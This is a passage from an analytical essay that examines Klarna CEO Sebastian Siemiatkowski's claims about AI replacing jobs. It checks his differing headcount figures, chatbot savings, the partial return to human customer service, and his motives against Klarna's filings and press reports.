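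This is a good reply to Siemiatkowski's X post of January 2025, which moved directly from what AI can do to claims about whole jobs. But it covers only one occupation, which is unusually favourable because it has a lot of unmet demand. The job of an agent who answers basic questions about refunds consists almost entirely of that task. Even where a job's purpose survives, fewer people may be needed to serve it. Huang also says that AI has created more than half a million jobs, but the net effect is unclear without the number it has eliminated.

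Replying to the warnings, Sam Altman admitted at a conference in Sydney that he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level white-collar jobs by then than it had, and that his "intuitions were just off". He no longer expected the "jobs apocalypse" that some AI companies, including his own, had talked about.

Amodei also softened his tone, a few months after Siemiatkowski had sided with him. Even if AI automated 90% of jobs, he said, people would do the remaining 10% and be vastly more productive. If he meant 90% of the work within each job, one person could do what ten do now, so employment would fall unless demand for the work grew tenfold. Demand for some kinds of work might grow that much, but demand for customer service probably wouldn't, because few people want to contact Klarna ten times as often.

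CTV News noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were both expected to list their shares, and that polls showed growing public hostility to AI, so their leaders had reasons to sound reassuring. Huang, whose company sells AI chips, has similar reasons. These motives don't make the reassurances false. Altman's account of the past two years fits the payroll data better than a forecast of imminent mass unemployment does, and an executive who says that AI has displaced few people so far isn't downplaying job losses. Siemiatkowski's accusation is fairer against anyone who treats the low displacement so far as proof that AI won't displace many people later.

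## How the warnings sat beside Klarna's claims of savings

Siemiatkowski often cites Klarna as evidence that AI can shrink an office workforce. Klarna has halved its staff since the end of 2022 while doubling its revenue. But AI is only one cause of the fall in staff, and he has given at least four different starting points for it.

### The headcount

The most reliable counts come from the prospectus for Klarna's stock market listing, as summarised by Banking Dive (2025), and from Klarna's *Annual Report 2025*. FXC Intelligence's *Are Klarna’s AI-led job cuts a model for the payments industry?* (September 2024) gives the mid-2022 peak. Siemiatkowski gave the latest figure himself in an interview in Semafor's *Klarna on the fight for ‘top of wallet’* (2026).

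| Date | Employees | Change over the year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2022 | about 6,500 | | FXC Intelligence |
| End of 2022 | 5,527 | | Banking Dive |
| End of 2023 | 4,352 | −21% | Banking Dive |
| End of 2024 | 3,422 | −21% | Banking Dive |
| End of 2025 | 2,795 | −18% | Klarna |
| June 2026 | about 2,700 | | Semafor |

The 2025 count leaves out 354 consultants and all the outsourced customer service agents.

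Three of the starting headcounts Siemiatkowski gave fit this table, because he was counting from different dates. In ITPro's *Klarna has stopped hiring amid its relentless AI efficiency drive*, he said staff numbers had fallen by 22% in a year to 3,500, which implies a starting figure of about 4,500, close to the count for the end of 2023. According to Verdict, the 5,000 he cited in August 2024 referred to "active positions" about twelve months earlier. The 6,000 he gave Semafor fits the second half of 2022.

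Siemiatkowski's figure of 7,400 is an outlier, well above the reported peak. He used it on Bloomberg Television after the listing, according to HRreview's *AI halved Klarna workforce without layoffs, says chief*. He may have been including consultants, who added about 12% to Klarna's staff in 2024 and 2025. Adding the same proportion to 6,500 gives about 7,300.

The choice of starting point changes the size of the drop. A drop from 7,400 to 3,000 is 59%, while the drop from the end of 2022 to the end of 2025 is 49%. ChatGPT came out on November 30, 2022, so any starting headcount much above 5,527 includes people who left before Klarna could have used it.

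### Why Klarna shrank

In May 2022, Klarna announced that it was laying off 10% of its staff, about 650 people. The layoffs came after investors had turned against technology companies, and had nothing to do with generative AI. That summer, Klarna raised money at a valuation of $6.7 billion, 85% below the year before. Siemiatkowski has partly blamed the company's losses on his own overhiring, according to *CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski’s blunt truths about Klarna’s AI-first future* (Edgecliffe-Johnson, 2025).

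The 2023 fall of 1,175 is harder to explain. About 500 of those people were probably the workers whom Klarna moved to the contractor Foundever that September, so their jobs did not necessarily disappear. Siemiatkowski announced the hiring freeze only in December, and the chatbot went live worldwide after the year ended. According to Hogg, a Klarna spokesperson said at the time that AI did not directly explain the 2023 reduction. But in its March 2025 prospectus, Klarna attributed the 2023 and 2024 reductions to a decision to cut headcount and become more efficient "by leveraging AI".

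AI has a better claim to the falls of 2024 and 2025. Klarna's figures for 2025 nearly match the 20% annual attrition that Siemiatkowski cites, with 740 departures and a turnover rate of 22%. Subtracting 740 from the 3,422 employees at the start of the year leaves 2,682, so Klarna must have hired about 110 people to finish with 2,795. (It calculates turnover from a slightly lower starting count, which would put hiring closer to 170.)

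AI partly explains how Klarna managed without the employees it lost through attrition, but the remaining staff may also have worked harder. FXC Intelligence found that Klarna's average rating on Glassdoor, a site where employees review their employers, fell from 3.8 out of 5 in 2022 to 3.0 in 2024. Several critical reviewers complained of high workloads and stress. People who post reviews aren't a representative sample, but these complaints are what one would expect if the remaining staff had taken on some of their former colleagues' work.

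The hiring freeze has also left Klarna with fewer young employees. The number aged 30 or under fell by 39% in 2025, from 775 to 474, while the number over 50 stayed at 53. Some of the younger group turned 31, but a company that hardly hires will have few young employees whatever its reason for not hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the same pattern in American payroll data.

### The forecast for 2030

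In February 2026, Siemiatkowski said he expected Klarna to shrink from 3,000 employees to fewer than 2,000 by 2030, without layoffs, Munis reported. At that rate, the workforce would shrink more slowly than it had before.

To shrink from 3,000 employees to 2,000 in four years, Klarna would need a net drop of just under 10% a year. If 20% of the staff leave each year, about 600 people would go in the first year, and Klarna could replace about 310 of them and still shrink at that rate. Over the four years it could hire more than 1,000 people. If it hired nobody, it would fall below 2,000 employees within two years and have about 1,200 after four.

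So Klarna could replace about half the employees who leave and still meet the forecast, whereas in 2025 it replaced fewer than a quarter. The forecast is also less ambitious than the 2,000 employees Siemiatkowski spoke of in 2024, without giving a deadline. FXC Intelligence calculated then that Klarna would get close to that number by the end of 2025 if it kept shrinking at the same rate, but it ended the year with almost 800 more.

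### Savings and pay

For the first half of 2024, Klarna reported that AI tools had saved $10 million in marketing. Sales and marketing costs fell by 14%, or about $25 million, to $153 million in those six months. Even if the whole $10 million was saved in that period, most of the reduction had other causes. Sales and marketing costs have since risen again, reaching $128 million in the second quarter of 2026, 38% more than a year earlier (Klarna, 2026).

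Klarna's claims about its chatbot have grown more slowly than the company. In November 2025 Siemiatkowski told investors that the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents, up from 700, and had saved $60 million, according to Global Payroll Association's *[Sweden] Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (2025). It is unclear whether the $60 million was one year's saving or the total since launch. In June 2026 he put the number of agents at about 850, so it had apparently stopped rising.

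Customer service and operations cost Klarna $58 million in the second quarter of 2026, 14% more than a year earlier, while active consumers increased by 8%. The chatbot may still be saving money, since revenue rose by 27% and these costs might have grown faster without it. But outsiders can't check the saving against Klarna's accounts, because the accounts don't show what Klarna would have spent without the chatbot.

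Klarna's favourite measure is revenue per employee. Its *Form 6-K* (2026), a filing with the American securities regulator, reports $1.24 million, 3.6 times the 2022 level. Headcount halved and revenue doubled over this period, so the ratio would have roughly doubled even if nobody had left. Part of the revenue growth came from longer, interest-bearing loans and from selling such loans to investors. The ratio also excludes outsourced agents, so moving 500 people to a contractor raises it even if they keep doing the same work.

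Siemiatkowski says Klarna has shared the savings with its staff and increased their compensation by nearly 50%. If he means the average, individual employees may have received much less, since the average also rises when lower-paid people leave. Klarna has lost many of its youngest workers, and engineers have become a larger share of the staff. Between 2022 and 2023, the average salary rose by only about 5%, and some Glassdoor reviewers in 2024 complained that they weren't getting raises. Most of the increase must have come later, if it reached salaries at all. Klarna's spending on share-based pay rose by two-thirds in 2025, and the value of that pay depends on the share price.

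The savings haven't yet made Klarna reliably profitable. It reported a net profit of $21 million for 2024, the year it showed to prospective shareholders, but Fintech Takes noted that this included a $171 million gain from selling one of its businesses, Klarna Checkout. It lost money again in 2025. In the second quarter of 2026 it made $9 million, and in the third it lost $65 million on revenue of $1.009 billion, a loss $30 million smaller than a year earlier (Klarna, 2026).

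### The return to human support

In May 2025 Siemiatkowski admitted that Klarna had gone too far, according to Contrary Research. He said it had focused too much on cost when organising customer service and had ended up with "lower quality". Klarna would now recruit people so that customers could always reach a human. Many took this as a confession that the chatbot had failed. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, said Klarna had "overpivoted" on AI.

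Siemiatkowski disputes this version. When Semafor's Liz Hoffman said to him in June 2026 that Klarna had replaced workers with chatbots and then backtracked, he called that "actually incorrect" and complained of "tons of misquotes". He said that the chatbot took over the simplest questions and handled them well, and that Klarna then concluded that talking to a human would become "a VIP thing" and require a different type of agent, with better pay and better tools.

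His account mostly fits what he said in 2025. He made the same admission to Hoffman, that Klarna had historically thought about customer service primarily in terms of cost. The dispute is over whether the "lower quality" came from the AI or from how Klarna had organised the whole service. He conceded that AI can miss things when a company's systems don't give it the right information, and that customers who feel unfairly treated won't accept a refusal from a robot. Klarna also gave the chatbot more work over the same period, so it added people without cutting back on AI.

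Siemiatkowski became less careful in what he said about the agents. In 2024 he hedged his claim that the chatbot had cost nobody a job, but by 2026 he said flatly that "nobody lost their job", and he offered no new evidence. He became more careful about Klarna's own staff. In 2023 and 2024 he had promised to shrink the workforce without layoffs, but by 2026 he said there had been "not many" layoffs.

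Siemiatkowski told neither Edgecliffe-Johnson nor Hoffman how many new agents there were or what they were paid. According to its annual report, Klarna hired between 110 and 170 people in 2025 across all jobs, so any larger group of new agents must have worked as consultants or for contractors. Klarna also still describes its customer service as outsourced in the report. The return to human support therefore seems to have been a modest change, smaller than the headlines or his talk of a new type of agent would suggest.

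### Candour, publicity or passing on the cost

Siemiatkowski presents his warnings as candour. He told Edgecliffe-Johnson that some Silicon Valley chief executives reassure audiences about new jobs and then say in private, "Oh my God, the jobs are gone", which he called dishonest. He has also said things that hurt Klarna, which supports that claim. He forecast a recession three months before asking investors to buy shares in Klarna, a lender, which was likely to make the shares harder to sell. His talk of halving the workforce also drew anger on social media, and some employees wrote on Glassdoor that they feared layoffs.

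But someone can sincerely believe a warning and still exaggerate the evidence for it. Starting from 7,400 rather than 5,527 makes AI look more powerful, and so does leaving out the Foundever transfer. Siemiatkowski also varies his message by audience. Two days after Fortune reported his forecast of "a lot of turmoil", he celebrated the 49% fall in headcount in his February 2026 letter to shareholders. He said Klarna was sharing the value with "the people driving it", but didn't mention anyone who might lose work.

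Publicity for the listing explains some of this. After the collapse in Klarna's valuation, its investors needed a convincing story about profits. FXC Intelligence thought Klarna was talking so much about AI partly to signal its long-term prospects to investors, and Hogg suspected the same. When Klarna listed in New York in September 2025, at $40 a share, it sold 5 million new shares and raised $169 million after costs. Existing shareholders sold more than 29 million shares in the main offering, so they had far more to gain from a high price than the company did.

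Siemiatkowski repeated his warning on Bloomberg Television the month after the listing and on the 20VC podcast in February 2026, which suggests that the listing wasn't his only reason for giving it. This is limited evidence against the publicity reading, because the head of a listed company still wants its shares to rise, and Klarna's had fallen by about 59% by that February. A better argument is that he could advertise the savings without warning that society was unprepared, and did so in the shareholder letter.

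A harsher view is that he wants the state to pay for the damage while Klarna keeps the gains. The benefits he describes go to investors, the remaining employees and customers, who get faster answers, but not to outsourced agents. In its annual report, Klarna calls these agents people "directly influenced by our business model and decisions", and it audits their workplaces every year. It lists excessive overtime, low wages, poor safety and a lack of freedom to organise as harms to its suppliers' workers, but not losing work to Klarna's chatbot.

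Klarna has its own reason to fear mass unemployment, because borrowers who lose their jobs may not repay. Its credit losses were 7.9 billion Swedish kronor in 2025, or roughly $870 million at the exchange rate used in its 2026 forecasts. A 7% rise in those losses would cancel out the $60 million that the chatbot is supposed to have saved.

Klarna can protect itself better than most banks, though. Its loans last about 40 days on average, and Siemiatkowski told Semafor that the typical balance is about $100. If the economy worsens, Klarna can tighten its lending rules and have more than half of its loans on the new terms within about 60 days. But the people it turns down lose access to credit just when they need it. Klarna's exposure is also growing, since longer interest-bearing loans rose from 5% to 9% of its volume in 2025.

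This exposure gives Siemiatkowski a reason to want government support for displaced workers, but hardly any reason to stop cutting jobs himself. Klarna keeps all the savings from its cuts, and a few hundred fewer jobs won't noticeably affect how many of its 122 million customers repay. It would be hurt only if thousands of other companies made similar cuts, which it can't prevent. He could therefore be sincere in calling for government action while running Klarna as he does.

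Siemiatkowski wants support for displaced workers, but he objects to one obvious way of paying for it, which is high taxes on successful entrepreneurs. He told Edgecliffe-Johnson that such taxes hold back new companies in Europe because they leave fewer rich people to invest. He also said he loves capitalism "as long as democracy puts some limits" on it.
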